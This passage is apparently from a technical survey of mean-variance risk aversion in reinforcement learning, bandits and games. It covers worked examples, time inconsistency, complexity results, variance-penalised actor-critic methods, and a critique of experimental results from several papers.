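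- **Two independent samples.** The agent takes E[G] from one set of episodes and the derivative of E[G] from another. This is the double sampling that gives the problem its name. Some researchers have claimed that it requires a simulator, but Luo and colleagues point out that an agent that can run several complete episodes already has what it needs.
- **A running mean.** The agent carries an estimate of E[G] over from earlier episodes and changes its policy slowly enough for the estimate to keep up. The mean has to move faster than the policy, or it will describe a policy that the agent no longer follows.
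- **An auxiliary variable.** The square of E[G] is the largest value that 2yE[G] − y² can take as y varies. *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2018) uses this identity to alternate between improving y and improving the policy. While y stays fixed, no product of expectations remains.

None of these removes the noise in G²w. In the example, a single play gives 20,000, 0 or −3,200 for a quantity that averages 3,400. Luo and colleagues blame this squared term for the unstable policy updates in their experiments with variance penalties.

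### What counts as one payoff

With a fixed λ, an agent that scores its total payoff doesn't become more willing to gamble as it plays more rounds. At λ = 0.01, it prefers a sure 40 dollars per round to a coin toss, however many rounds it plays. If it scores its average payoff instead, the variance penalty shrinks with more rounds. The value of n tosses is then 50 − 25/n, so the agent prefers the tosses from three rounds onwards.

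A penalty can also fade because the agent measures the wrong variance. A method by Panda and colleagues keeps several copies of the agent's table of estimated values, each of which randomly skips about half of the updates, and penalises the sample variance across copies. This measures the uncertainty of the estimates, which is closer to the variance of an average than to the variance of a return. Their convergence proof requires the penalty to be bounded but does not require it to be accurate. The proof also assumes that the learning steps shrink towards zero. Under that assumption, the copies converge to the same values and the penalty disappears, even if the returns still vary.

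*Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of variance that a designer might want to keep low. In a clinical trial, the designer might care about the variance of each round's payoff, since every round is a different patient. For a financial security, the designer might care about fluctuation within the one sequence of payoffs that actually occurs. Someone saving for retirement may care only about the variance of the final total.

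*Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) gives an example that shows how far these can diverge. One action always pays 0 and another always pays 1. The table compares an agent that alternates between them with one that picks an action at random at the start and keeps it, and adds a third that picks at random every round. All three average 0.5 per round over many runs of 100 rounds.

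| Variance of | Alternates | Picks once and keeps it | Picks every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs within one run (average over runs) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| A single round's payoff, across runs | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total of 100 rounds, across runs | 0 | 2,500 | 25 |
| Average of 100 rounds, across runs | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

The agent that keeps its action looks safe to an observer who watches one run, but its total is by far the most variable across runs. The return variance is the variance of the total if an episode consists of all 100 rounds, and the variance of a single round if each round is its own episode.

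### Mean-variance bandits

A **multi-armed bandit** is a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, or arms, each with an unknown payoff distribution. The agent's **regret** is how much worse it scores than it would have by playing well with full knowledge of the arms. Sani and colleagues applied the mean-variance objective to bandits, using the variance within a run. Their algorithm MV-LCB estimates each arm's score, adds an optimistic margin for error, and plays the arm that looks best. Arms with few plays have wide margins, so the agent keeps testing them.

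The margins show how slowly variance estimates become reliable. In a run of 1,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent that cares only about variance would use a margin of 0.42 even for an arm it had played every round, which is more than the largest possible variance, 0.25. With 100,000 rounds, the margin would be about 0.05.

Regret here comes from playing bad arms, as in ordinary bandits, and from switching between arms with different means, which adds variance. Sani and colleagues call this second source exploration risk. Suppose two arms give fixed but different rewards and the agent cares only about variance. Both arms are equally good, so MV-LCB divides its plays evenly between them forever, and the variance within the run stays at a quarter of the squared difference between the rewards.

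Sani and colleagues' other algorithm, ExpExp, tests all arms equally for a fixed period and then plays only the one that looked best. With two arms and 14,000 rounds, the testing lasts 200 rounds. Over n rounds, its regret per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/3) for any set of arms, but MV-LCB does better on easy problems. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, proved that no algorithm can improve on the 1/n^(1/3) rate in the worst case, whereas agents that maximise expected payoff can achieve 1/√n. But for a fixed set of arms, MV-LCB's total regret grows only logarithmically, the same rate as without risk aversion.

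Vakili and Zhao also found that always playing the best single arm isn't necessarily optimal when variance is measured within a run. In their example, the agent plays twice. The first arm has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second has mean 1 and variance 2.1. At λ = 1, the first arm is better by itself. But if its first payoff is above 0.5, that payoff is closer to the second arm's mean than to the first's, and switching gives a better combination of mean and variance. This rule reduces their measure, for which lower is better, from 1 to below 0.7.

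If the designer instead penalises the variance of each round's payoff across runs, a single arm is optimal, but learning which one adds more regret. Vakili and colleagues showed that each round's regret then includes the variance caused by the agent's own choice. With two arms whose means differ by Δ, an agent that plays one of them with probability p adds p(1 − p)Δ², the between-cases term in the law of total variance. If an agent tests two nearly equal arms and then commits to one, its choice depends on luck, so every later payoff varies across runs with that choice. Committing early, as ExpExp does, keeps the variance within a run low, but here it adds regret in every remaining round. Vakili and colleagues proved that in the worst case total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for every algorithm, even if the agent sees the payoffs of all arms after each round.

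Later work has improved the algorithms and extended them to other measures of risk. *Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Mean-Variance Bandits* (Zhu and Tan, 2020) replaced the optimistic margin with random draws from the agent's beliefs about each arm, and the resulting algorithms clearly outperformed margin-based ones in simulations. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) proved that an algorithm of this type achieves the lowest possible regret in the long run for any continuous risk measure, including mean-variance. Chang's definition of regret counts each play of an inferior arm but not the variance that switching adds, so the result doesn't contradict that of Vakili and colleagues. The result also requires payoffs with a bounded probability density, which excludes the coin toss and most matrix games, because their payoffs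 take only a few values.

Tatlı, Mukherjee and Prashanth (2025) found in *Risk-sensitive Bandits* that, for a wide range of risk measures, the agent does best by mixing arms permanently. They designed algorithms that learn the right proportions instead of a single best arm.

### Opponents who change their play

Bandit results like these assume that each arm's distribution stays fixed, but in a game it changes whenever an opponent revises her strategy. Suppose she plays one action for 500 rounds, giving the agent a payoff of 0 each time, and another for the next 500, giving it 2 each time. The pooled mean and variance are both 1, although the payoff in each round was certain given her action. At λ = 0.75, the agent scores its action at 0.25 and would give it up for a sure payoff of 0.5, even though the action now yields 2 in every round.

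The agent's own exploration can have the same effect. If one action always yields 2 and the agent tests another that always yields 0 in a tenth of its rounds, its payoffs have a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36. Keeping a separate payoff record for each action removes this variance. The agent should remove it if it will later stop testing, but not if its policy will keep randomising, because the variance is then part of the return variance. Separate records don't remove the variance caused by an opponent's exploration, because that exploration changes the payoff from the same action.

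Even-Dar, Kearns and Wortman showed in *Risk-Sensitive Online Learning* (2006) that older payoffs can also hurt a learner that has adapted correctly. Their learner sees the payoffs of every option and can divide its stake among the options, and they did not assume that the payoffs follow a fixed distribution. Its score is the mean minus the standard deviation of its payoffs so far. In their example, option A pays 2 or 0 with equal probability for n rounds and then 1 for another n rounds, while option B always pays 0.25.

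After n rounds, A typically has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so its score, the mean minus the standard deviation, is 0, while B's is 0.25. After 2n rounds, A's standard deviation has fallen to 0.71 and its score has risen to 0.29, above B's. A learner that backed B for the first n rounds and then switched to A has a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.375, so it scores only 0.25. It now earns the same as A in each round, but the jump from 0.25 to 1 raised its standard deviation. If it had backed A from the start, it would have been behind B after n rounds. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that no online algorithm can avoid a lasting shortfall of this kind, even with only two options.

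Their remedy is to compare each payoff with the average over a recent window instead of the whole history. Regret per round then vanishes as long as the window grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. A related method discounts old payoffs gradually. With a step size a, the agent updates its mean m and variance v after each payoff x as follows:

v_new = (1 − a)(v + a(x − m)²)

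m_new = m + a(x − m)

The next table shows these methods applied to the opponent who switches after 500 rounds. The discounted estimate uses a = 0.02, which gives it about the same effective sample size as a window of 100.

| Rounds since the switch | All payoffs | Last 100 payoffs | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

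The windowed estimate changes sharply after the switch and later shows no trace of it, while the pooled estimate rises for 500 rounds and then falls slowly. But a short window makes rare losses harder to detect. A window of 100 plays has a 90% chance of missing the disaster, which occurs with probability 0.001 on each play. No window length solves both problems, and an agent needs some idea of how fast its opponents change to choose a length.

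*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) derives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on regret when the arms' mean payoffs drift over time. Even when payoffs have no variance, the agent must return to arms it has abandoned in case they have improved. Zhang's agent maximises expected payoff, so the only drawback of these checks is the payoff it gives up. For an agent that penalises the variance of its payoffs, the checks can also add exploration risk.

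*Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) combines risk aversion with changing costs, but it uses CVaR instead of variance. It compares the agent with the best decision in each round, which suits changing conditions better than a comparison with the best fixed decision.

### Firms that learn about their rivals

A Bayesian agent starts with a belief about the mean and variance and revises it after each observation. According to *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), Zhu and Tan's algorithm for normally distributed payoffs represents uncertainty about the variance with a gamma distribution over its inverse. The initial belief keeps the estimate from dropping immediately to zero. For example, if an agent starts with an estimate of 999 and gives it the weight of 10 plays, 1,000 identical payoffs reduce the estimate to about 10, a hundredth of the true variance in the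 disaster example. The initial belief therefore protects the agent only while it carries substantial weight.

Yazar (2024), in *Bayesian Fictitious Play in Oligopoly*, applies similar beliefs to firms that choose how much of the same product to make. The price falls as total output rises, so each firm's profit depends on its rivals' output. The firms treat that output as random, with an unknown mean and variance, and update their beliefs from the prices they observe. If the price is a − bQ for total output Q, a firm that makes q units has a profit variance of b²q²V, where V is its estimate of the variance of its rivals' combined output. With a constant cost of d per unit, the output that maximises its mean-variance score is

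q = (a − d − b × expected output of rivals) / (2b + 2λb²V)

A higher V makes the firm produce less, because every unit it sells exposes it to the uncertain price.

Suppose two firms have a = 100, b = 1, d = 10 and λ = 0.01. If both always assume V = 50, they settle at 22.5 units each, still guarding against risk even though neither firm's output varies any longer. If they also estimate V, Yazar shows that, for identical firms that start close enough to equilibrium, the estimate falls to zero and output rises to the risk-neutral Nash equilibrium, which is 30 units each here. In this example the mistaken belief benefits both firms, because together they produce 45 units, the same as a monopolist would, and each earns 1,012.50 instead of 900.

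Yazar's firms give every past observation equal weight, like the pooled estimate in the table. This works because their rivals' adjustments shrink over time, so the early swings matter less as the record grows. A rival that kept changing strategy would keep V above zero. So would real shocks to demand, since a firm that sees only the price can't tell whether customers or competitors moved it.

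## Penalising variance over many steps

An agent that makes a single decision can score each option and pick the best. For a series of decisions, the usual method is dynamic programming, which finds the best last action for every situation, then the best second-to-last action given what will follow, and so on. Most reinforcement learning relies on this idea in some form. It fails under a variance penalty because variance depends on how an outcome differs from the others that could have happened, while dynamic programming considers only the rest of the current episode.

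### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose a coin pays 10 or 0. After it lands, the agent can take another 10 or nothing. At λ = 0.3, the four possible plans score as follows:

| Plan | Total after a win | Total after a loss | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the second 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Take it only after a loss | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take it only after a win | 20 | 0 | 10 | 100 | −20 |
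| Never take it | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 | −2.5 |

The best plan is for the agent to refuse the second 10 after a win, so that its total is 10 whether it wins or loses. This again violates dominance, since always taking the money never pays less and pays more half the time.

Now suppose the agent has won the coin toss. If it applies the same objective to the rest of the episode, it compares a certain 10 with a certain 0. Neither has any variance, so it takes the 10. It would do the same after a loss, so it ends up following the plan that scores 7.5. This is called **time inconsistency**, where a plan that is optimal for an agent at the start stops being optimal once the agent has carried out part of it.

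The law of total variance explains the reversal. Before the toss, the variance of the total includes the variance between the average after a win and the average after a loss. Refusing the second 10 removes that part. After the toss, only one case is left, so there is no variance between cases to remove, and the agent just loses 10 by refusing.

An agent that doesn't foresee its change of mind can end up worse off. If someone offers it a guaranteed 9 instead of the game, it declines because its plan is worth 10, then switches to the plan that scores 7.5. A policy that is fixed after training avoids this problem because it carries out the original plan.

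Time inconsistency can also make an agent deliberately lose rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a decision maker with unexpectedly large early rewards may try to lose some of them later to keep the variance small. For example, if investors judge a fund manager by the mean and variance of the year's return, one who is far ahead in June has a reason to lose money before December.

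Exponential utility doesn't cause this reversal, and an agent that uses it always takes the second 10. The quantity e^(−α(past + future)) is the product of e^(−α × past) and e^(−α × future), so the rewards already collected multiply every option by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged.

### What the agent has to remember

With a variance penalty, a policy that remembers everything can do better than one that sees only the current state, which is not the case in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the state after the toss doesn't record the result, the agent has to treat wins and losses alike, and its best policy is to always take the money, which scores 7.5.

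Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this with a similar game, in which both amounts are 1 and the agent can also quit at the start with nothing. If the variance must be zero, a policy that sees the reward so far can guarantee a total of 1, while one that sees only the state and the time has to quit and gets 0.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that, if policies may randomise, an agent that uses only the time, the current state and the total reward so far can achieve any combination of mean and variance that is possible using its whole history.

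### A recursion for the variance

Computing the variance of a given policy is much easier than finding the best policy. Let Q(S, A) be the expected return when the agent takes action A in state S and then follows its policy. After one step, it has a reward R and faces a new state S′ and action A′. The surprise in that step is

δ = R + γQ(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)

The return G differs from its expected value by this surprise plus whatever surprises follow:

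G − Q(S, A) = δ + γ(G′ − Q(S′, A′))

where G′ is the return from the next step onwards. Squaring both sides produces a cross term, but it averages to zero, because the later surprises average to zero whatever happened in this step. The variance of the return therefore satisfies

Var(S, A) = E[δ² + γ² Var(S′, A′)]

Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021) build the algorithm in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* on this direct form. Sobel's less direct method from 1982 squares G = R + γG′ to get a recursion for the average squared return, then subtracts the square of the expected return. Jain and colleagues chose the direct form partly because earlier tests had found it more reliable when value estimates are noisy.

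In the coin game, an agent that always takes the second 10 expects a total of 15 before the toss. If it wins, it gets 10 now and 10 later, a surprise of +5. If it loses, it gets only the later 10, a surprise of −5. The last step adds no surprise, so the variance is 25. Under the best plan, the agent gets 10 now and 0 later if it wins, and 0 now and 10 later if it loses. Its total is always the 10 it expects, so the variance is 0.

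The recursion doesn't give the agent a way to improve its policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can switch to the best-looking action in each state, because a higher value in a later state never lowers the value of an earlier one. In the coin game, taking the second 10 after a win has a higher mean than refusing it, and both choices have zero variance from that point on. But taking it also makes a win worth more, so the toss now brings surprises of ±5. According to *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017), Sobel's study contained no algorithm for finding the best policy.

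### Why the best policy is hard to compute

Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether any policy has at least a given mean and at most a given variance is NP-hard, whether or not policies may randomise. In their setting, the planner knows the whole model, which has finitely many states, actions and steps, and rational rewards and probabilities. NP-hardness means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

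Their proof uses an episode that ends immediately half the time, with a total of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through a series of states, each with a number that the agent must either gain or lose. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses always cancel. With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 they can, because 3 + 5 − 8 = 0, but with 3, 5 and 9 they cannot. Deciding whether a long list of large numbers can cancel in this way is a well-known NP-hard problem.

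The theorem is about a limit on variance, but adding a bonus reward of 1/λ to the longer branch extends the argument to a penalty. If the total reward on that branch is x, the agent's score is x/2 − λx²/4, which reaches its maximum of 1/(4λ) at x = 1/λ. So the agent can reach the maximum only if its other gains and losses on that branch cancel.

Part of the difficulty comes from large numbers. If there are T steps and every reward is a whole number between −K and K, the reward so far can take at most 2KT + 1 values. With 20 steps and rewards between −10 and 10, that is 401 values. A planner can then treat each combination of state and reward so far as a separate state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms of this kind that approximate the best trade-offs between mean and variance as closely as desired, in time polynomial in K. Planning is harder when the agent is restricted to simpler policies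 that depend only on the state and the time. The problem is then *strongly* NP-hard, meaning that it remains hard even when all the numbers are small.

### Guessing the mean in advance

The variance is hard to optimise because it measures distances from a mean that itself depends on the policy. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, replace the mean with a guess y and maximise

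E[G − λ(G − y)²]

For any policy, this expression is at most the true score, and the two are equal when y is the policy's mean. Maximising it over both y and the policy therefore gives the best possible score.

Once y is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem in which it collects its rewards and, at the end, receives a penalty of λ times the squared difference between their total and y. Dynamic programming solves this as long as the state includes the difference between y and the reward collected so far. The agent therefore has an optimal policy that never randomises.

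Xia and Yu's algorithm alternates between setting y to the mean of the current policy and using dynamic programming to find the best policy for that y. The true score never falls between rounds, and the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, though it may stop at a local optimum, a policy that beats similar policies but not necessarily all others.

That happens in the coin game. If the agent starts by always taking the second 10, then y = 15. After a win, taking gives 20 − 0.3 × 5² = 12.5 and refusing gives 10 − 0.3 × 5² = 2.5, so it keeps taking and stays at a score of 7.5. If it starts with y = 10, taking after a win gives 20 − 0.3 × 10² = −10 and refusing gives 10, so it refuses, which is the best plan. The outcome switches at a starting value of y = 13⅓.

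An agent that still measures its total against y = 10 after winning refuses the second 10, as planned. It departs from the plan only if it recalculates the mean after the toss.

In Xia and Yu's numerical tests, the algorithm always found the global optimum for investment portfolios and for controlling a queue, but only local optima for managing an inventory. They also derived a condition that guarantees a global optimum, and the portfolio problem satisfies it.

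### Learning from whole episodes

An agent that doesn't know the model has to improve its policy from experience. The algorithm that Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor introduced in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* keeps a running mean m, which avoids the double-sampling problem. With a plain variance penalty, the updates after an episode with return G are

m ← m + a(G − m)

θ ← θ + b[G − λ(G² − 2mG)]z

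θ stands for the parameters of the policy, and z is the sum over all steps of the derivative of the log-probability of the action taken. The step size b has to shrink faster than a, so that m keeps up with changes in the policy. The published version penalises only variance above a chosen limit, so it also keeps a running estimate of the variance and increases the penalty as the excess grows. Tamar and his co-authors proved that the algorithm converges to a local optimum and tested it on a portfolio problem.

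The coin game has two local optima for this kind of method as well. Suppose the agent can see whether it has won, always takes the second 10 after a loss, and takes it with probability q after a win. Its score is then

10 − 10q + 7.5q²

The score falls until q = ⅔ and then rises. An agent that starts below ⅔ and follows the slope uphill reaches q = 0 and a score of 10, while one that starts above ⅔ ends at q = 1 and a score of 7.5.

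The update gives every action in an episode the same credit for the result, which makes learning noisy. Actor-critic algorithms reduce the noise by learning a separate estimate, the critic, of what follows each action, and using it to adjust the policy, the actor. Tamar and Mannor (2013), in *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms*, have the critic estimate both the expected future reward J and the expected square of the future reward M. The square of the total is

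past² + 2 × past × future + future²

An action can't change the first term. Its effect on the variance therefore depends on

M + 2 × (reward so far) × J − 2 × (mean return) × J

When an agent that has already won 10 is offered a second 10, the penalty for taking it, before multiplying by λ, is 100 + 200 − 20 × (mean return). The penalty for refusing is 0. If the mean return is 10, taking the money gives a value of 100, which becomes a penalty of 30 at λ = 0.3. This exceeds the gain of 10, so the agent learns to refuse. If the mean return is 15, the penalty is 0 and the agent learns to take the money.

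Tamar and Mannor's algorithm needs one episode per update. They proved that it almost surely converges to a local optimum if the critic learns faster than the actor and uses features compatible with the policy. Their policy depends only on the current state, though, so the agent can refuse after a win only if the designer includes the reward so far in the state.

### A critic for the variance

Jain and colleagues' algorithm, variance-penalised actor-critic (VPAC), learns after every step instead of waiting for the episode to end. It uses the variance recursion to train a second critic, which is written V here:

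Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + a_Q δ

V(S, A) ← V(S, A) + a_V [δ² + γ²V(S′, A′) − V(S, A)]

The actor then makes actions with a high Q − λV more likely, applying discount weights to later steps. The value critic has to learn fastest, followed by the variance critic and then the policy. Jain and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy in problems with finitely many states and actions.

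However, the actor's update penalises only the variance still to come. In the coin game, no variance is left after the toss, so the penalty is zero and VPAC learns to take the second 10, like the agent that reconsiders after the toss. It does so even if it starts at q = 0.1, where taking the money more often lowers its score. The update can point in the wrong direction because it leaves out the effect of a later choice on the size of earlier surprises.

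Their objective also leaves out the variance that comes from the agent's own randomisation over its first action. If the agent flips a coin to choose between a sure 40 dollars and a second coin flip that pays 100 dollars or nothing, the objective includes a variance of 1,250 instead of the full 1,275.

Neither problem matters much in Jain and colleagues' main experiment. An agent crosses a four-room grid to reach a goal worth 50. One patch of the grid gives random rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, and all other squares except the goal give 0. An agent that maximises expected return has no reason to avoid the patch, but VPAC learned to go around it. Over 100 training runs, its average return was about the same as an ordinary actor-critic's, but the variance of its returns was much lower. The variance was also lower than that of two versions of Tamar and Mannor's algorithm.

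In this grid, the agent chooses its route before it faces any risk, so an algorithm that considers only future rewards can handle it. The experiment doesn't test whether VPAC would make a later choice to offset earlier luck. An agent that never does this isn't maximising the mean-variance objective for the whole return, though some designers may prefer such an agent.

### Penalising the variance of each step

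Another approach gives up on the return variance and penalises the **per-step variance**, the variance of the reward R at a single step drawn from the policy's long-run distribution of states. With discounting, early steps are more likely to be drawn. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a substitute for return variance because of a bound that Bisi and colleagues had proved in 2020:

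Var(G) ≤ Var(R) / (1 − γ)²

The bound can be exact or very loose. Suppose γ = 0.99. One agent tosses a coin at the start and then gets either 1 at every step or 0 at every step. Its return is 100 or 0, with a variance of 2,500. Another agent gets 0 and 1 alternately, so its return never varies. Both have a per-step variance of about 0.25, which gives a bound of 2,500 for both.

In the coin game, the per-step variance ranks the plans in the opposite order. The reward at a randomly chosen step has a variance of 18.75 when the agent always takes the second 10 and 25 when it refuses it after a win. A per-step penalty suits designers who want steady rewards within an episode, and Bisi and colleagues argued for it because it captures short-term risk and usually produces smoother behaviour.

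The per-step variance is easier to optimise, partly because it involves the squares of single rewards instead of the square of a whole return. Its long-run version also doesn't require memory, since a policy that sees only the current state can be optimal. But the objective still contains a squared mean, (E[R])², which depends on the policy. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a maximum over an auxiliary variable y, the same device as for (E[G])² earlier. Their method, **mean-variance policy iteration** (MVPI), repeats two steps:

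1. Set y to the average per-step reward of the current policy.
2. Find the best policy for the modified reward r − λr² + 2λry.

The modified reward equals r − λ(r − y)² plus a constant, so it penalises distance from y, the previous round's average. With λ = 0.5 and y = 2, rewards of 2 and 4 are both worth 4 to the agent, and a reward of 6 is worth 0. The modified reward therefore also punishes good surprises, now at single steps.

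Since y is fixed during the second step, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can perform that step, including those that reuse old data. If the agent solves each step exactly, the objective never falls from one round to the next. As with Xia and Yu's algorithm, this doesn't guarantee a global optimum.

Zhang and colleagues combined MVPI with TD3, a standard algorithm for controlling robots, and tested it on eight simulated tasks with random noise added to every action. They trained each agent for a million steps with λ = 1, repeated this ten times, and measured the returns of the final policies over 100 episodes. Two of the tasks showed almost no change from ordinary TD3. The other six changed as follows:

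| Task | Mean return | Variance of return | Mean divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% | +32% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% | +42% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% | +81% |
| Half-cheetah | −44% | −98% | +285% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% | +130% |
| Walker | −55% | −88% | +30% |

Zhang and colleagues trained the agents to reduce the per-step variance, and the variance of the return fell too. The average return hardly changed in the first three tasks but fell by about half in the last three. Whether the lower variance is worth the lost return depends on λ, and Zhang and colleagues used the same λ for every task although the scale of the returns differed.

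They also tested three earlier methods that penalise the variance of the whole return, including that of Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor. With one exception, agents trained with these methods learned almost nothing in any task. The methods were not developed for neural networks, so the result shows that they are hard to scale up, not that return variance is the wrong thing to penalise.

### Replacing the variance critic with a statistic

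In September 2026, Panda and colleagues proposed a way to do without a variance critic. They penalise the spread of the agent's own value estimates, which they measure in two ways. The bootstrap version compares ten copies of the value table, as explained earlier. The other version, called random scaling, looks at how one table's estimates move during training. If an action's estimate after update i is Q_i and the average over all n updates is Q̄, it computes

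(1/n²) × the sum over j of [(Q₁ − Q̄) + … + (Q_j − Q̄)]²

Statisticians developed both techniques to put confidence intervals around estimates. Panda and colleagues reason that an uncertain value estimate corresponds to a high return variance, so the same numbers can serve as a penalty.

They tested this on a 12-by-12 grid with a patch of random rewards in the middle, much like the grid of Jain and colleagues. With random scaling and a penalty weight of 0.1, the variance of the return fell 83%, from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average return stayed about the same. In a continuous version of the task, the two techniques each reduced the variance by 40% to 50% compared with an ordinary actor-critic. Both techniques did about as well as VPAC without a second critic.

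The reasoning behind the penalty is weaker than these results. The spread of value estimates measures uncertainty about the mean return, so the bootstrap penalty can fade as the agent gathers data even if the returns still vary.

Random scaling compensates for this by scaling the uncertainty back up, but it uses the total number of updates, not the number of times the agent has tried the action. If an action's one-step payoff has a variance of 100, the statistic averages about 17 in the long run when the agent tries the action at every step and about 1,700 when it tries it once every hundred steps. An action can therefore look risky just because the agent seldom tries it. Panda and colleagues cap the penalty, which limits this effect without correcting it. The statistic also doesn't settle on a fixed value. Even with unlimited data, its standard deviation across training runs is about 90%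 of its average.

Even with exact variances, the method would count the variance of a single gamble again at every step leading up to it, because it subtracts the penalty at each step of the recursion for expected return. Like VPAC, it also penalises only the variance still to come. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy generally differs from the one that the true variance would produce.

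On the grid, these faults may do little harm. The random patch produces noisy value estimates, so the penalty is high where it should be. Once the agent starts avoiding the patch, the penalty there rises because the patch is less familiar. A fairer test would include safe states that the agent seldom visits, to see whether it avoids those too.

Panda and colleagues' second test concerns the manufacture of superconducting wire. The agent adjusts the current and voltage of a heater, and its reward depends on the wire's critical current, the largest current the wire can carry without loss. With random scaling and a penalty weight of 0.01, the standard deviation of the critical current late in the episode fell from 55.4 to 14.1 amperes, or by 74%. The standard deviation of the episode's return fell by 63%. The average critical current also fell, from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes, or by 6.3%.

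They conclude that random scaling suits this problem better than the bootstrap, which reduced the standard deviation of the return by only 44%. The full results don't support that conclusion:

| Penalty weight | Standard deviation of return, random scaling | Standard deviation of return, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.78 | 4.48 |
| 0.001 | 5.11 | 4.58 |
| 0.01 | 2.52 | 5.55 |
| 0.1 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
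| 1 | 4.16 | 4.13 |

Random scaling and the bootstrap both reach a minimum of 2.52. Random scaling shows the larger reduction, 63% against 44%, only because it starts from 6.78 rather than 4.48. Those starting values are in the first row, where the penalty weight is zero and the two methods should be the same algorithm. Each figure comes from only ten training runs, so the gap between the starting values may be chance. The bootstrap needed a larger penalty weight, but the weights aren't comparable because they multiply different quantities.

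The agent also never controlled a real production line. Panda and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 58,240 sensor readings from 970 minutes of production and trained the agent on that model. They then added random noise that grows when the heater approaches its operating limits or when the agent changes the settings abruptly. They based the threshold for the heater effect on the data but chose the strength of the noise themselves. The reductions of 74% and 63% therefore depend on how closely that noise resembles the variation in a real factory.

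## Four ways of applying the variance penalty in a game

In a game, a player's payoff can vary because the environment is random, because the other players randomise their actions, or because she randomises her own. A player who dislikes variance could penalise all of this variation or only part of it, and she could take averages before or after measuring the variance. Researchers have made different choices and sometimes given them similar names. The choice affects which strategies are in equilibrium and whether any equilibrium exists.

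### The four scores

Suppose a player chooses action a with probability p(a), her opponents choose actions b with probability q(b), and the environment makes a random draw ξ. Her payoff is u(a, b, ξ). Each of the four constructions subtracts λ times a different part of the payoff's variance from her expected payoff.

- **Cell by cell.** The player replaces each cell of the payoff matrix with its mean minus λ times its environmental variance. She then maximises the expected value of the adjusted cells.
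- **Action by action.** She scores each of her actions by its mean minus λ times its variance, counting both the environment and her opponents' mixing. She then averages these scores using her own probabilities.
- **All at once.** She subtracts λ times the variance of her payoff from all sources, including her own mixing.
- **Average first.** For each possible draw of the environment, she averages her payoff over everyone's mixed strategies. She then penalises the variance of that average across environments.

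The earlier game with both strategic and environmental randomness shows how far these differ. Against y₁ and y₂, player 1 gets 1 + ξ and 0 from x₁, and 2 and −1 from x₂, where ξ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose she plays x₁ half the time and her opponent plays y₁ three quarters of the time. Her expected payoff is 1, but the variance she penalises ranges from 0.14 to 1.38:

| Construction | Variance penalised | In the example | Shape in her own probabilities | Equilibrium guaranteed |
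|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first | Var(E[u given ξ]) | 0.14 | Concave | Yes |
| Cell by cell | E[Var(u given a and b)] | 0.38 | Linear | Yes |
| Action by action | E[Var(u given a)] | 1.31 | Linear | Yes |
| All at once | Var(u) | 1.38 | Convex | No |

For any fixed strategies, the penalties never decrease from one row to the next. Averaging first gives the smallest penalty because payoffs in different cells can partly cancel out. Scoring by action adds the variance from the opponents' mixing. Scoring all at once also adds the variance between the average payoffs of the player's own actions, which is small here because the averages are 0.75 for x₁ and 1.25 for x₂. The same λ can therefore make a player mildly cautious in one construction and strongly cautious in another.

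### Which papers use which

Scoring all at once is the most literal version of the mean-variance objective, because it penalises the whole return variance. A Nash equilibrium between players who score themselves this way is a **mean-variance Nash equilibrium**. Dulleck and Löffler (2021), in *μσ Games*, use this construction, with λ written as r/2. Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, use it too, but their players minimise costs and so add the variance instead of subtracting it, which means that what they call a concave cost is a convex payoff. They credit the payoff version to earlier work by Amos Fiat and Christos Papadimitriou.

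The players in *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers* (Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang, 2026) learn from a record of how often the opponent has chosen each action, and use it to score each of their own actions separately. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) calls this separate scoring "action-dependent risk aversion".

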